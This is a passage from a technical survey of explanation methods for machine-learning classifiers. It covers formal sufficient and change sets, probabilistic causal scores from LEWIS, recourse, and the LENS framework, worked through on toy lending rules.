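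A lender with 59 valid reasons for a denial can choose which to disclose, and logic alone gives no grounds for preferring one. Feature attribution makes this choice unnecessary by giving every feature a number, but the duality does not determine that number. Ignatiev and colleagues compared change sets with SHAP on 100 images of handwritten digits that a model classified as real or computer-generated. For each image, they pooled the pixels in the 100 smallest change sets, about 60 of the image's 784 pixels on average, and took the same number of pixels from the top of SHAP's ranking. The overlap was 40%, compared with about 8% expected by chance, so the two are clearly related, but most of SHAP's top pixels were not in the pool.

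The theorem covers changes that lead to any decision other than the original, which matters when more than two decisions are possible. If a lender can approve an application, deny it or refer it to an underwriter, some of the minimal change sets for a denial may lead only to a referral. Ignatiev and colleagues describe how to search for changes that lead to a chosen outcome, but the duality does not extend to those changes.

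The definitions also range over all inputs, including impossible ones. Suppose everyone with a short history also has small savings. Low income and a short history then guarantee a denial by Lender A for every applicant who can exist, so savings is unnecessary in {income, history, savings}. The change set {debt, savings} is useless as a remedy because it leads to an applicant with a short history and sound savings, who cannot exist. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring such constraints can produce a very large number of redundant sufficient sets. The duality still holds if "all inputs" means all possible applicants. The sufficient sets then become {income, debt} and {income, history}, and the change sets become {income} and {debt, history}.

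### How hard the sets are to find

Removing features one at a time takes few steps, but each step requires checking every input that matches the remaining values. This check is easy for some models. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers among those for which one explanation can be found in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a power of the problem's size. Both lenders' rules are monotonic because an extra fault never turns a denial into an approval, so one can test whether some faults are sufficient for a denial by making every other feature sound and running the model once.

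Finding a sufficient set with the fewest possible features is *NP-hard* even for a decision tree, which means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. However, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all of a tree's minimal change sets, including the smallest, in polynomial time. Each path to a different decision gives a candidate set, made up of the features on which the applicant departs from that path, and the method keeps the minimal candidates. Converting the change sets into sufficient sets can still be slow. If the change sets are twenty pairs with no features in common, there are 2²⁰ minimal sufficient sets, over a million, because each one is formed by choosing one feature from every pair. For neural networks, finding even the smallest change set is NP-hard.

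One way to shorten sufficient sets is to require only that the decision stand with some chosen probability δ. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a value function v(S), the probability that the decision stands when the features in S are fixed and the rest vary at random, and a matching function for the probability that it changes when the features in S vary. Fixing another feature can make a sufficient set insufficient when δ is below 1, but not when δ is 1. For example, if all sixteen possible applicants are again equally common, Lender B denies 11/16 of them when nothing is fixed. For a person whose only fault is low income, fixing debt at its sound value lowers the probability of denial to 1/2. Removing features one at a time may therefore stop too early, at a set that would stay sufficient if several features were removed together but not if any single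 one were.

Averaging over everybody's decisions removes the problem. At Lender B, the average probability that the decision stands rises from 0.57 with nothing fixed to 0.64 with debt fixed, although it falls for the person above. Bassan and colleagues prove that both averaged functions are always *monotone*, meaning that adding a feature never lowers them. If the features are also independent, the averaged function for sufficient sets is *supermodular*, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one inside it. The averaged function for change sets is then *submodular*, meaning that a feature adds at most as much to the larger set. None of the three properties holds in general for single decisions, and this difference has large consequences for computation.

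| Task, for a chosen probability δ | One decision | Average over all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient set for a decision tree, independent features | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Minimal sufficient or change set for a neural network or tree ensemble, fixed dataset | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Set with the fewest features, same models, fixed dataset and independent features | No bounded approximation unless P = NP | Approximation within a constant factor |

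The easy column is of little use to a rejected applicant, because a set of features that settles most people's decisions may not settle theirs. It helps more that worst cases are often rare. According to Marques-Silva's survey, solvers for logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables even though the general problem is NP-hard. However, the evidence on explanations comes from fairly small models.

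### When no sufficient explanation exists

With a fixed list of features, as in a loan application, a sufficient set always exists. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that one may not exist for inputs of varying size, such as texts and molecules, when the explanation has to be part of the input. They call an input a *co-bound* if it occurs whole inside another input with a different label. The positive review "great" is a co-bound because it occurs inside the negative review "not great". No part of a co-bound can guarantee its label, since even the whole input does not. If there are no co-bounds, every input is a sufficient explanation of itself, even if no smaller part of it is. A method that always gives sufficient explanations therefore exists if and only if there are no co-bounds.

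Weinbauer and colleagues found co-bounds in nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and text. In a collection of short texts labelled by sentiment, 21% of the entries were co-bounds, partly because it includes phrases cut from longer entries. The share of co-bounds can be a poor guide to how much relabelling would remove every conflict. Only 2.2% of the entries in ENZYMES, a set of proteins in six classes, are co-bounds, but at least 82% of the data would have to be relabelled, almost as much as if every protein were given the same label. For at least one of these proteins, no explanation can guarantee the label with a probability above 18%. In Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, relabelling 0.35% is enough. These figures are for the datasets' own labels, so a model that makes errors could have more or fewer co-bounds.

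For tabular data, the problem with minimal sufficient sets is their length. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, explained 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with an average of 27 features. Minimal sufficient sets averaged 9 features for tree ensembles and almost 20 for small neural networks. Minimal change sets averaged about two features for both types of model.

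### From a change set to advice

A change set lists features without giving their new values. This is harmless for the two lenders, because each feature has only one alternative value. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, object that when features have more than one alternative, such a set shows only that some change to them would reverse the decision, and is useless to a person who isn't told which change.

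*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* adds a witness and a support to a change set. The *witness* is an altered input that gets a different decision and differs from the original only on the change set. The *support* is a set of other features that, if they keep their present values, guarantee the new decision whatever values the remaining features take. Suppose an applicant to Lender B has low income and high debt but a sound history and savings. The change set is {income}, the witness is the same person with a sound income, and the support is {history, savings}. Once income is sound, Lender B will approve the applicant as long as history and savings stay sound, whether or not debt comes down. Knowing the support would have helped Beckers's applicant, who spent the savings that the loan depended on. The guarantee still treats the features as separate, so it does not predict whether a new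 job would alter the applicant's savings.

One finds a support by computing a minimal sufficient set for the witness's decision and removing the changed features. Every such set contains all the changed features, because a missing one could return to its old value without affecting the new decision, and the change set would not have been minimal. The same reasoning can be used to test counterfactuals from other methods. When the 2026 study computed sufficient sets for DiCE's counterfactuals, at least one changed feature was missing in 22.6% of cases for tree ensembles and 9.2% for neural networks, which means DiCE had recommended a change that the person could have skipped. The method of Wachter and colleagues altered about 20 features on average, though it minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number.

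The supports were often long. For tree ensembles, 58% of features were free to vary on average, so the advice covered many possible futures. For neural networks, the average was only 17%, and in 22% of cases the guarantee covered only the witness. Choosing a better witness raised the average to 22% and reduced the share of cases where the guarantee covered only the witness to 12%. Advice from such a network often amounts to changing two features and leaving almost all the others as they are.

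Amgoud and Cooper start from nine axioms that a counterfactual method might satisfy. They prove that certain combinations are impossible and show that the compatible ones lead to five types of explanation. Their terms differ from those used so far. A *necessary reason* is a set of values behind the current decision whose loss would reverse it, while a *sufficient reason* is a set of values whose presence would bring about a different decision. For the applicant with low income and high debt at Lender B, the five types give the following minimal answers.

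| Type | What it consists of | Answer at Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values that everyone denied has | None |
| Sceptical necessary | The person's own values, such that changing them all, in any way, reverses the decision | Low income |
| Global sufficient | Values that guarantee approval for anyone | Sound income and low debt, or sound income, history and savings |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values the person lacks | Sound income and low debt |
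| Credulous sufficient | New values that reverse the decision if the rest stays as it is | Sound income |

Nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce the credulous type. In this example, the credulous answer is the shortest of the three sufficient answers, but it is the only one that can fail if something else about the applicant changes. The longer global answer consists of the new income plus the support.

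One of the impossibility results shows why a stronger guarantee can't simply replace the credulous type. No method can always return an answer, name only values the person lacks, and guarantee a different decision for anyone who has those values. For example, Lender B denies an applicant whose only weakness is low income. It would also deny their exact opposite, who has a sound income but high debt, a short history and small savings. The opposite has every value the first applicant lacks, so no combination of those values guarantees approval. A higher income alone would still get the first applicant the loan, because their debt, history and savings are already sound, but an explanation restricted to values they lack cannot include those.

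## How do probabilistic contrastive counterfactuals score a feature?

Minimal sufficient sets and minimal change sets treat each of a person's features as if it could change without affecting the others, but a higher income usually brings larger savings. LEWIS, a system that Galhotra and colleagues presented in 2021, estimates how a decision would change if one feature changed and the features it affects changed as a result. They named it after David Lewis, a philosopher who analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals (Wang, Galhotra and colleagues, 2021, *Demonstration of Generating Explanations for Black-Box Algorithms Using Lewis*). LEWIS works without access to the model's internals, but it needs records of inputs and decisions and a diagram showing which features affect which.

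### One sentence and three scores

Each LEWIS explanation has the same form. For people with a certain feature value who received a certain decision, it gives the probability that they would have received the opposite decision if they had had some other value. In Galhotra and colleagues' loan example, the model turned down an applicant called Maeve, who would have had a 28% chance of approval with a different loan purpose. It approved Irrfan, who would have had a 53% chance of denial with a worse credit history.

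Maeve's figure is a *sufficiency score* and Irrfan's is a *necessity score*. Let x be the better of two values of a feature and x′ the worse, let o be approval and o′ denial, and let k be the *context*, meaning whatever other facts one chooses to hold in common. As before, a subscript marks an intervention. The scores are Pearl's three probabilities of causation within a context:

$$NEC=P(o'_{x'}\mid x,o,k),\qquad SUF=P(o_x\mid x',o',k),\qquad NESUF=P(o_x,\,o'_{x'}\mid k).$$

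The necessity score covers approved people who have the better value, the sufficiency score covers denied people who have the worse one, and the combined score, NESUF, covers everybody in the context. Maeve's 28% and Irrfan's 53% therefore describe different groups. Unlike Shapley values, these scores don't sum to a meaningful total. A feature with five possible values has ten pairs of values to compare, each with its own scores.

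### From everyone to one person

The scores are *global* when the context is empty, and they cover the whole population. *Contextual* scores cover a group, such as applicants under 30. *Local* scores cover one person, and the context contains all of that person's other features.

The difference matters at Lender B. Suppose that all sixteen possible applicants are equally common and that no feature affects another. The table gives the sufficiency score of a sound income for denied applicants with a low income.

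| Context | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5/8 |
| Low debt | 1 | 1 |
| High debt | 1 | 1/4 |
| High debt and short history | 1 | 0 |
| High debt, short history and small savings | 1 | 0 |

At Lender B, the global score of 5/8 averages over all applicants, while contextual scores separate them. In a demonstration on the German credit data, Wang and colleagues found that bank account status had a higher necessity score among younger people, so a poor status was more likely to cause a younger applicant to be rejected.

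### Why one person's score can lie between 0 and 1

The local scores in the table are all 0 or 1 because a deterministic rule gives a definite answer once every input is known. A score for one applicant can still be 28% under such a rule if we don't know what the rest of the applicant's record would look like after the change.

Suppose income affects savings and nothing else links the two. Three quarters of people with a low income have small savings, compared with half of people with a sound income. An applicant to Lender B has a low income, high debt, a sound history and small savings. If we change only the income in the record, Lender B still denies the loan, because debt is high and savings are small. But if the applicant had actually had a sound income, they might also have had sound savings, and Lender B would then have approved the loan. The sufficiency score of a sound income is the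 probability that this applicant's savings would have been sound too.

In a group of twelve people with a low income, nine have small savings and three have sound savings. If all twelve had a sound income, six would have sound savings. Anywhere from zero to three of those six could be people who already had sound savings, so between three and six of the nine would move from small to sound. The applicant's score is therefore between 1/3 and 2/3. More data on income and savings would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same person with both incomes. If we assume that a higher income never reduces anyone's savings, exactly three of the nine move, and the score is 1/3.

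*Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that the unrecorded influences on each variable are independent of those on the others. Under this assumption, even when every variable in a case is recorded, each step of the causal process has a range of possible values like the one above, and any combination of values from those ranges is possible. In one example, a first event makes a second more likely, the second makes a third more likely, and all three occur. The probability that the third would not have occurred without the first can be anything from 0.375 to 1.

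The range also depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider processes that remain random even when all their causes are fixed. If savings were random in this way once income is given, the applicant's small savings would carry no information about what they would have saved on a higher income. The score would then be 1/2, the rate of sound savings among people with a sound income. Watson and Beckers prove that, without further assumptions, random and deterministic processes allow exactly the same range of answers.

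LEWIS's formulas for estimating scores require a context made up of features that the scored feature does not affect, but a local score puts every feature in the context. For this applicant, a context of high debt and sound history gives a score of 1/2, but that averages over people with small savings and people whose savings were already sound. If we add small savings to the context, the formula gives 0 because it compares only people with the same savings, which removes the effect we wanted to measure. The definition of a local score still makes sense in such a case, but the formulas do not estimate it.

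### What the causal diagram supplies

A causal diagram has an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects. LEWIS uses it to determine which features would change along with the one being scored, and which ones to adjust for when comparing people. Suppose that older people tend to have higher incomes and longer credit histories. If we compare approval rates for high and low earners without adjusting for age, we attribute some of the effect of credit history to income. Comparing people of the same age removes this error.

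Pearl's *back-door criterion* is a test for choosing which set of features, C, to adjust for. Roughly, C together with the context must block every path in the diagram that links the feature to the model's inputs through a common cause, and must contain nothing that the feature affects. If such a set exists, we can calculate from past records how often people would be approved after an intervention.

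That is still not enough for an exact score, because the scores concern what would happen to the same people under two different values. The extra assumption is *monotonicity*: the better value never turns an approval into a denial, even through its effects on other features. Under this assumption, as Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Feature Attribution and Recourse via Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, show, the scores are

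$$NEC=\frac{\sum_c P(o'\mid c,x',k)\,P(c\mid x,k)-P(o'\mid x,k)}{P(o\mid x,k)},$$

$$SUF=\frac{\sum_c P(o\mid c,x,k)\,P(c\mid x',k)-P(o\mid x',k)}{P(o'\mid x',k)},$$

$$NESUF=\sum_c\bigl[P(o\mid c,x,k)-P(o\mid c,x',k)\bigr]P(c\mid k).$$

The sum in the sufficiency formula is the approval rate that people with the worse value would have if they had the better one. We subtract their current approval rate, which leaves the share whose decision would change, and divide by the share who are currently denied. When features are independent, no adjustment is needed, and the formula reduces to the PN formula that gave 3/7 for high debt at Lender B.

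### Bounds without monotonicity

If the better value might harm some people, the records and the diagram give only a range. With every probability taken within the context k, the bounds are

$$\frac{P(o,x)+P(o,x')-P(o_{x'})}{P(o,x)}\le NEC\le\frac{P(o'_{x'})-P(o',x')}{P(o,x)},$$

$$\frac{P(o',x)+P(o',x')-P(o'_{x})}{P(o',x')}\le SUF\le\frac{P(o_x)-P(o,x)}{P(o',x')},$$

$$P(o_x)-P(o_{x'})\le NESUF\le\min\{P(o_x),\,P(o'_{x'})\}.$$

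A lower bound below 0 counts as 0, and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1.

We can derive the bounds on sufficiency by counting. For the upper bound, we count the people who would be approved if everyone had the better value, then subtract those who already have it and were approved. At most this many denied people with the worse value could gain approval. For the lower bound, we count the people who would be denied if everyone had the better value, then subtract those who already have it. At most this many denied people with the worse value would still be denied, so the rest of that group must be approved.

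For a two-valued feature, the bounds on NEC and SUF are the same as Tian and Pearl's. The bounds on NESUF are the ones Tian and Pearl give when only the effects of interventions are known. They also give tighter bounds that combine these effects with records of past decisions.

Of the sixteen applicants to Lender B, seven have high debt and are denied. If everyone had low debt, eight applicants would be approved, four of whom already have low debt. So at most four of the seven could gain approval, which makes the upper bound on the score for debt 4/7. The lower bound is 3/7, which is also the exact score under monotonicity. Changing one feature here doesn't change the others, so someone who can run Lender B's rule can find the exact score by counting, while someone who has only the records needs the bounds.

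The agreement between the lower bound and the exact score is general. Tian and Pearl note that their estimates under monotonicity remain valid lower bounds when monotonicity fails. The sufficiency formula subtracts the number of people the better value would harm from the number it would help, so it understates the score by the number harmed divided by the number of denied people with the worse value. Suppose that 100 people have the worse value and that the better one would turn a quarter of their approvals into denials. If ten of them are approved, the error is 2.5/90, or about 3 percentage points. If 50 are approved, it is 25 percentage points.

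### Later work on bounds and estimates

Much of the research since 2024 has been on narrowing these ranges or dropping some of the assumptions behind them. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) turn the known parts of a diagram into constraints in an optimisation problem. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated distributions for each of several diagrams. With six background variables, Tian and Pearl's range for PNS was 0.40 wide on average. An earlier method that used the best single variable reduced the width to 0.325, and Xie and Li's method reduced it to 0.317, so most of the narrowing came from using any background information at all. A range 0.3 wide will often be too wide to show which of two features matters more.

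Assumptions about individual processes can help more. In a network of five variables, Zhou and Sun found a range of 0.20 to 1 for the effect of one event on another in a single case. The range narrowed to 0.20 to 0.45 when they assumed that the intermediate variables and the outcome could not have been higher without the event. As in the savings example, only the upper end moved. Watson and Beckers instead relax the assumption that nothing unrecorded affects both the feature and the outcome. They set a limit δ on how far unrecorded factors may shift a person's probability of having the feature value, and derive the resulting bounds. An analyst can then see how strong hidden confounding could be before a conclusion no longer holds.

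Decisions with more than two outcomes need further methods. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) gives bounds that do not assume monotonicity and could be used for a credit score before a threshold is applied. It also reports that Tian and Wu developed statistically efficient estimators of PN and PS in 2025 for cases where the usual assumptions hold. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply PNS to regions of inputs. They look for a region such that being inside it is both necessary and sufficient for the model's output to fall in a given range.

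Someone who knows the full causal model, including its equations, can compute the scores directly. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) does this with a *twin network*, which runs the actual and altered cases on the same random background factors and keeps the runs that match what happened. In one example, Bob has bad credit. His credit has a PN of 0.90 and his gender has a PN of 0. Such precise scores depend on the equations being correct, and a lender would rarely know them.

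For images, one can generate the altered case. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, use the same scores for a classifier that labels photographs of faces as attractive or not. A generative model produces a face, and a second network computes how to shift the generator's internal code to increase or decrease an attribute such as baldness. The classifier then labels the new image. The necessity score is the share of positive labels that turn negative, and the sufficiency score is the share of negative labels that turn positive, with separate scores for increasing and decreasing an attribute. Generating the altered image avoids the need for bounds, but the scores depend on how the second network alters the face, and other attributes often change along with the intended one. Alipour and colleagues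 regard these joint changes as more realistic, since attributes can be related, but they make it harder to tell which attribute changed the label.

### Recourse with a required probability of success

*Recourse* means changes a person could make to get a better decision next time. Galhotra and colleagues look for the cheapest set of changes whose sufficiency score is at least some chosen level α. The user specifies which features the person can act on and what each change would cost. If a is the person's current values of those features and â the new ones, the search is

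$$\min_{\hat a}\;\text{Cost}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad SUF_{\hat a}\ge\alpha.$$

To estimate the sufficiency score, they take as context k only the features that the proposed changes would not affect, and they assume that k satisfies the back-door criterion. The requirement then becomes

$$P(o\mid\hat a,k)\;\ge\;P(o\mid a,k)+\alpha\,P(o'\mid a,k).$$

For example, if people like the applicant currently have a 20% chance of approval, a level of 0.9 requires changes that raise it to 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 92%. Galhotra and colleagues model the logarithm of the odds of approval as a weighted sum of the features. This makes the requirement a linear inequality, so a standard integer-programming solver can choose the changes, with at most one new value for each feature. Because the inequality comes from the lower bound on sufficiency, the recommendation depends on the diagram and the fitted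 model of approvals, but not on monotonicity.

The earlier applicant to Lender B has a low income, high debt, a sound history and small savings. Suppose that income still affects savings, and that the features to act on are income and debt, which are equally hard to improve. Raising income alone has a sufficiency score of 1/2, since half of people with a sound income have sound savings. Lowering debt alone scores 0, and doing both scores 1. If the required score is 0.9, the program recommends both changes, and if it is 0.5, the program recommends only raising income. A counterfactual search that treats the features as separate would never suggest raising income alone, because it would assume that savings stay small.

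However, the score describes people who share the context, including those with a low income and sound savings. This applicant has small savings, so if a higher income never reduces savings, the applicant's true chance is 1/3, lower than the 0.5 given with the recommendation.

### How well do the scores hold up?

Galhotra and colleagues compared LEWIS's feature rankings with those of SHAP and LIME on the German credit data, the Adult data (used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000) and COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. In Wang and colleagues' demonstration, LEWIS's global ranking on the German data was similar to SHAP's. But for one applicant classed as a bad risk, LEWIS ranked age much higher than SHAP or LIME did, because age affects credit history in the causal diagram.

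These real datasets don't record what would have happened to the same person with a different history or age, so a disagreement between LEWIS and SHAP cannot show which is better. Synthetic data can show this, because whoever generates the data knows the equations. On data modelled on the German set, Galhotra and colleagues made monotonicity fail by increasing amounts. The error in LEWIS's scores stayed under 5% as long as their measure of the violation was below 0.25. That is reassuring for data of this kind, but the calculation above suggests that the same amount of violation could cause larger errors where approvals are more common among people with the worse value.

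They also tested recourse on 1,000 synthetic applicants whom the model had rejected, with a required sufficiency of 0.9 and each step in a feature's value counted as one unit of effort. The recommendation that took the least effort was to improve credit history, which in turn improved other features. An earlier method, which treats features as independent, recommended improving several at once, including savings, housing and credit limit. The comparison favours LEWIS partly because LEWIS was given the diagram that had generated the data. In a test with 100 variables, raising the number of actionable features from 5 to 100 increased the running time from 1.65 to 8.35 seconds.

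For the real German data, one recommendation was that an older man with low savings and a poor credit history improve that history. Galhotra and colleagues made that change in his record and confirmed that it worked. This tests how the classifier responds to a new record, but not whether actually improving his credit history would change the rest of his record as the diagram implies.

For *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, Anadiotis independently reran the LEWIS experiments and reproduced most of the results in full. A few numbers differed slightly, but this did not affect the conclusions. Because the rerun used the original code and data, it supports the calculations but not the causal assumptions behind them.

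### Does an explanation need a causal model of the world?

The case of age is central to a dispute about what these explanations are for. Suppose that Lender B records whether applicants are under 25 but its rule ignores this, and that everyone under 25 has a short credit history while everyone else has a sound one. Changing only the age on an application never changes the decision, and a version of SHAP that fills in missing features from the whole population gives age a value of 0. But if a denied applicant under 25 had been older, their history would have been sound, and for 1 in 6 such applicants that would have been enough for approval. LEWIS therefore gives age a sufficiency score of 1/6, the same as a sound history.

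Galhotra and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP can be "incorrect and misleading" because they rely on correlations between a model's inputs and outputs. Watson and colleagues find this odd. They reply that people often use "necessary" and "sufficient" in a logical or purely probabilistic sense, and that a general framework should allow those uses along with causal ones.

The criticism seems too broad. LIME experiments on the model by changing the inputs and running the model on them, and SHAP does the same when it fills in missing features from the whole population. We don't need a causal diagram of the applicant's features to learn that Lender B's rule ignores age. The criticism fits better when SHAP fills in missing features from people who match the applicant, as the removal firm example showed.

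Galhotra and colleagues have a stronger case about advice. Beckers showed that treating features as separate is harmless when explaining a model's decision but not when forecasting what a pay rise would do. Watson and colleagues' logical and probabilistic readings cannot replace a causal one for such a forecast.

A developer checking which inputs Lender B's rule uses should get a score of 0 for age, but a regulator worried about young applicants might want the 1/6, since a lender can disadvantage a group through credit history without looking at age. The 1/6 requires an arrow from age to credit history in the causal diagram, which the user supplies in LEWIS. In the demonstration by Wang and colleagues, users can draw the diagram or edit a supplied one, which assumes that nothing else in the data affects age or sex. That assumption is easy to accept, but it is harder to settle whether savings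 affect credit history or the other way round. Two users who disagree about this could get different scores from the same model and records.

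## Can one framework contain attributions, rules and counterfactuals?

LEWIS needs a causal diagram, and its scores depend on how the user draws it. Watson and colleagues wanted a framework that leaves such choices to the user and still accommodates existing methods. They presented it in 2021 with a search procedure called LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), and expanded the argument in *Minds and Machines* in 2022. They claim that necessity and sufficiency are "the building blocks of all successful explanations".

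### Four ingredients and two measures

To use the framework, one first has to choose four things.

- **Model:** the function f to be explained, which returns one of two decisions.
- **Context:** a probability distribution over inputs, built from the person and a reference. It can be a whole population, or a set of records made by mixing the person's values with the reference's. It can also carry labels for things the model doesn't see, such as whether somebody intervened on income.
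- **Factors:** a finite list of yes-or-no conditions that an input can meet, such as "income is low and debt is high".
- **Preference order:** which factors the user would rather hear about. Shorter factors usually come first, but the order can be personal. Watson and colleagues imagine an applicant called Anne who has just started a job, and who would rather save more than quit to go to college.

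For a factor c and a decision y, the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity over the context are

$$PS(c,y)=P(f(z)=y\mid c(z)=1),\qquad PN(c,y)=P(c(z)=1\mid f(z)=y).$$

Sufficiency is the share of inputs with the factor that get the decision. Necessity is the share of inputs with the decision that have the factor. If we used the factor to predict the decision, sufficiency would be the precision and necessity would be the recall.

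Suppose again that each fault is present independently in half of applicants. Lender A then denies five of the sixteen possible applicants.

| Factor | Applicants with it | Of whom denied | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 8 | 5 | 5/8 | 1 |
| High debt | 8 | 4 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Low income, high debt | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Low income, short history | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Low income, short history, small savings | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/5 |

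We can also calculate sufficiency and necessity for the opposite factor and the opposite decision. Twelve applicants do not have both low income and high debt, and Lender A approves eleven of them, so not having both has a sufficiency of 11/12 for approval. Its necessity is 1, because no approved applicant has both.

### How LENS searches

The user sets a threshold τ for sufficiency. LENS then works as follows.

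1. Draw a sample of inputs from the context, or use all of them if there are few enough.
2. Sort the factors from most to least preferred.
3. Take each factor in turn. Skip it if LENS has already accepted one that the user prefers to it. Otherwise estimate its sufficiency, and accept it if this reaches τ.
4. Report the accepted factors with their sufficiencies, and the share of cases with the decision that at least one of them covers. This share is the *cumulative necessity*.

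Watson and colleagues call a factor *τ-minimal*, and so worth keeping, if it reaches the threshold and no factor preferred to it does. In most of their tests, they prefer a set of features to any larger set that contains it.

With that order and τ = 1, LENS returns two factors for denials by Lender A, {income, debt} and {income, history, savings}. The first covers 4/5 of denials and the second covers 2/5. One applicant has both, and together they cover every denial. If we lower τ to 0.6, LENS returns only low income, which has a sufficiency of 5/8. This explanation uses just one feature, but it also fits three applicants whom Lender A approves.

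Lowering τ can also raise the cumulative necessity. Suppose we allow at most two features per factor. At τ = 1, only {income, debt} qualifies, and one in five denials has no explanation. At τ = 0.75, {income, history} and {income, savings} also qualify, and the three factors together cover every denial. Watson and colleagues suggest adjusting τ until the explanation covers as many ways of reaching the decision as the user needs.

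The first of two theorems about LENS is that it returns all the τ-minimal factors and no others, assuming exact sufficiencies. This follows almost immediately, because LENS checks every factor that it has no reason to skip. The theorem does not show whether the user chose a sensible context or list of factors.

The second theorem covers sufficiencies estimated from a sample, where LENS runs a binomial test on each factor. By this theorem, no method with the same false positive rate finds more τ-minimal factors. That rate applies to each test separately, and a search may run hundreds of tests, though Watson and colleagues say that one can correct for this. A harder problem is that LENS can wrongly accept a longer factor as minimal when it fails to detect a shorter one. Low income only just passes at τ = 0.6, so a test on a modest sample could easily miss it, and LENS would then report {income,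 debt} as minimal. No factor can pass the test at τ = 1, because no finite sample rules out a sufficiency slightly below 1. At τ = 0.9 and a 5% error rate, even a factor that always works needs 29 matching cases to pass.

Watson and colleagues require the ordering of factors to be complete, meaning that it ranks every pair, but ranking by subsets leaves many pairs unranked. The unranked pairs are useful because LENS is supposed to offer several τ-minimal factors, and a complete order without ties would leave only one.

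### Four methods written as sufficiency

Watson and colleagues show that four existing measures are special cases of their sufficiency, each with a different context.

In SHAP, the value function v(S) is the average output with the features in S held fixed. If the output is a decision, this average is the probability that the decision stays the same, which is the sufficiency of holding S fixed. For the applicant with all four faults at Lender A, using all sixteen possible applicants as background, v is 5/8 for income and 1 for income with debt, as in the table. LENS leaves out the averaging that turns v into Shapley values. The match between v and sufficiency is exact only for decisions. SHAP often explains a score, and an average score can change without any decision changing.

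**Anchors.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Anchors* (2018) explains a decision with a rule, called an anchor, that the person satisfies and that nearly always leads to the same decision. The idea came from their earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). Explanations such as LIME's don't show how far from the person they still apply, so that paper distinguished how often people think they can predict the model (coverage), how often they are right (precision), and how much effort it takes. An anchor's *precision* is the probability that the decision stays the same when the rule's conditions hold and the other features vary, which is again a sufficiency. Among rules that are precise enough, the method looks for the one with the widest *coverage*, here the share of inputs to which the rule applies. For the same applicant and a precision threshold of 0.9, it should pick {income, debt}, which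 covers a quarter of applicants, over {income, history, savings}, which covers an eighth.

Watson and colleagues say that Anchors has nothing like their necessity. That seems too strong for a single rule, because by Bayes' theorem

$$PN=\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{coverage}}{P(y)}$$

when all the quantities refer to the same population. For {income, debt} this gives 1 × 1/4 ÷ 5/16 = 4/5, as before. The cumulative necessity of several rules is a real addition, since it depends on how much they overlap.

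**Counterfactual explanations.** Here the factor is a change to the person's record, and the preference order ranks changes by cost. The search is for

$$c^*=\arg\min_{c}\;\text{cost}(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad PS(c,1-y)\ge\tau,$$

the cheapest change that is sufficient for the other decision. As with LEWIS's scores for one person, the sufficiency is 0 or 1 unless something else varies, such as the reference people who supply the new values or the features that respond to the change.

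A context made from one person and one reference can yield both the reasons for a decision and the changes that would reverse it. Suppose the person is the applicant with four faults and the reference has none. If we copy the applicant's faults into the reference's record, the smallest sets that make Lender A deny the loan are the minimal sufficient sets found earlier. If we copy the reference's sound values into the applicant's record, the smallest sets that make Lender A approve it are the minimal change sets. With a less regular model, a single reference could give the wrong sets, because we would test only one way of filling in the other features.

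Pearl's probabilities of sufficiency (PS) and necessity (PN) require a context with two halves. The first half contains people with a low income whom the lender denied, after an intervention that makes their income sound. The second contains people with a sound income whom the lender approved, after an intervention that makes it low. A label records which half each case belongs to. PS is the sufficiency of the second half's label for denial, and PN is the sufficiency of the first half's label for approval. At Lender A, PS is 5/8 and PN is 1, as in the earlier table.

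The constructions are correct, but they show less than the word "unifying" suggests. All four use the sufficiency measure, and none uses the new measure of necessity. The context can be any distribution and the factor any label, so we could write almost any probability that comes from sampling as a sufficiency. For Pearl's probabilities, the difficult part is knowing what each person's record would look like after the intervention, and the framework assumes that the user already has those records. The framework is more useful as a common notation. For example, it makes clear that the competing versions of SHAP differ in their context, and that counterfactuals differ from anchors in their target decision.

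### Why a converse is not a cause

Watson and colleagues define necessity as the *converse* of sufficiency, so if sufficiency is P(y | c), necessity is P(c | y). The alternative is the *inverse*, P(not y | not c), which negates both the factor and the decision. The converse and inverse are logically equivalent, but their probabilities can differ, as in the earlier example of low income at Lender B, where they were 8/11 and 5/8.

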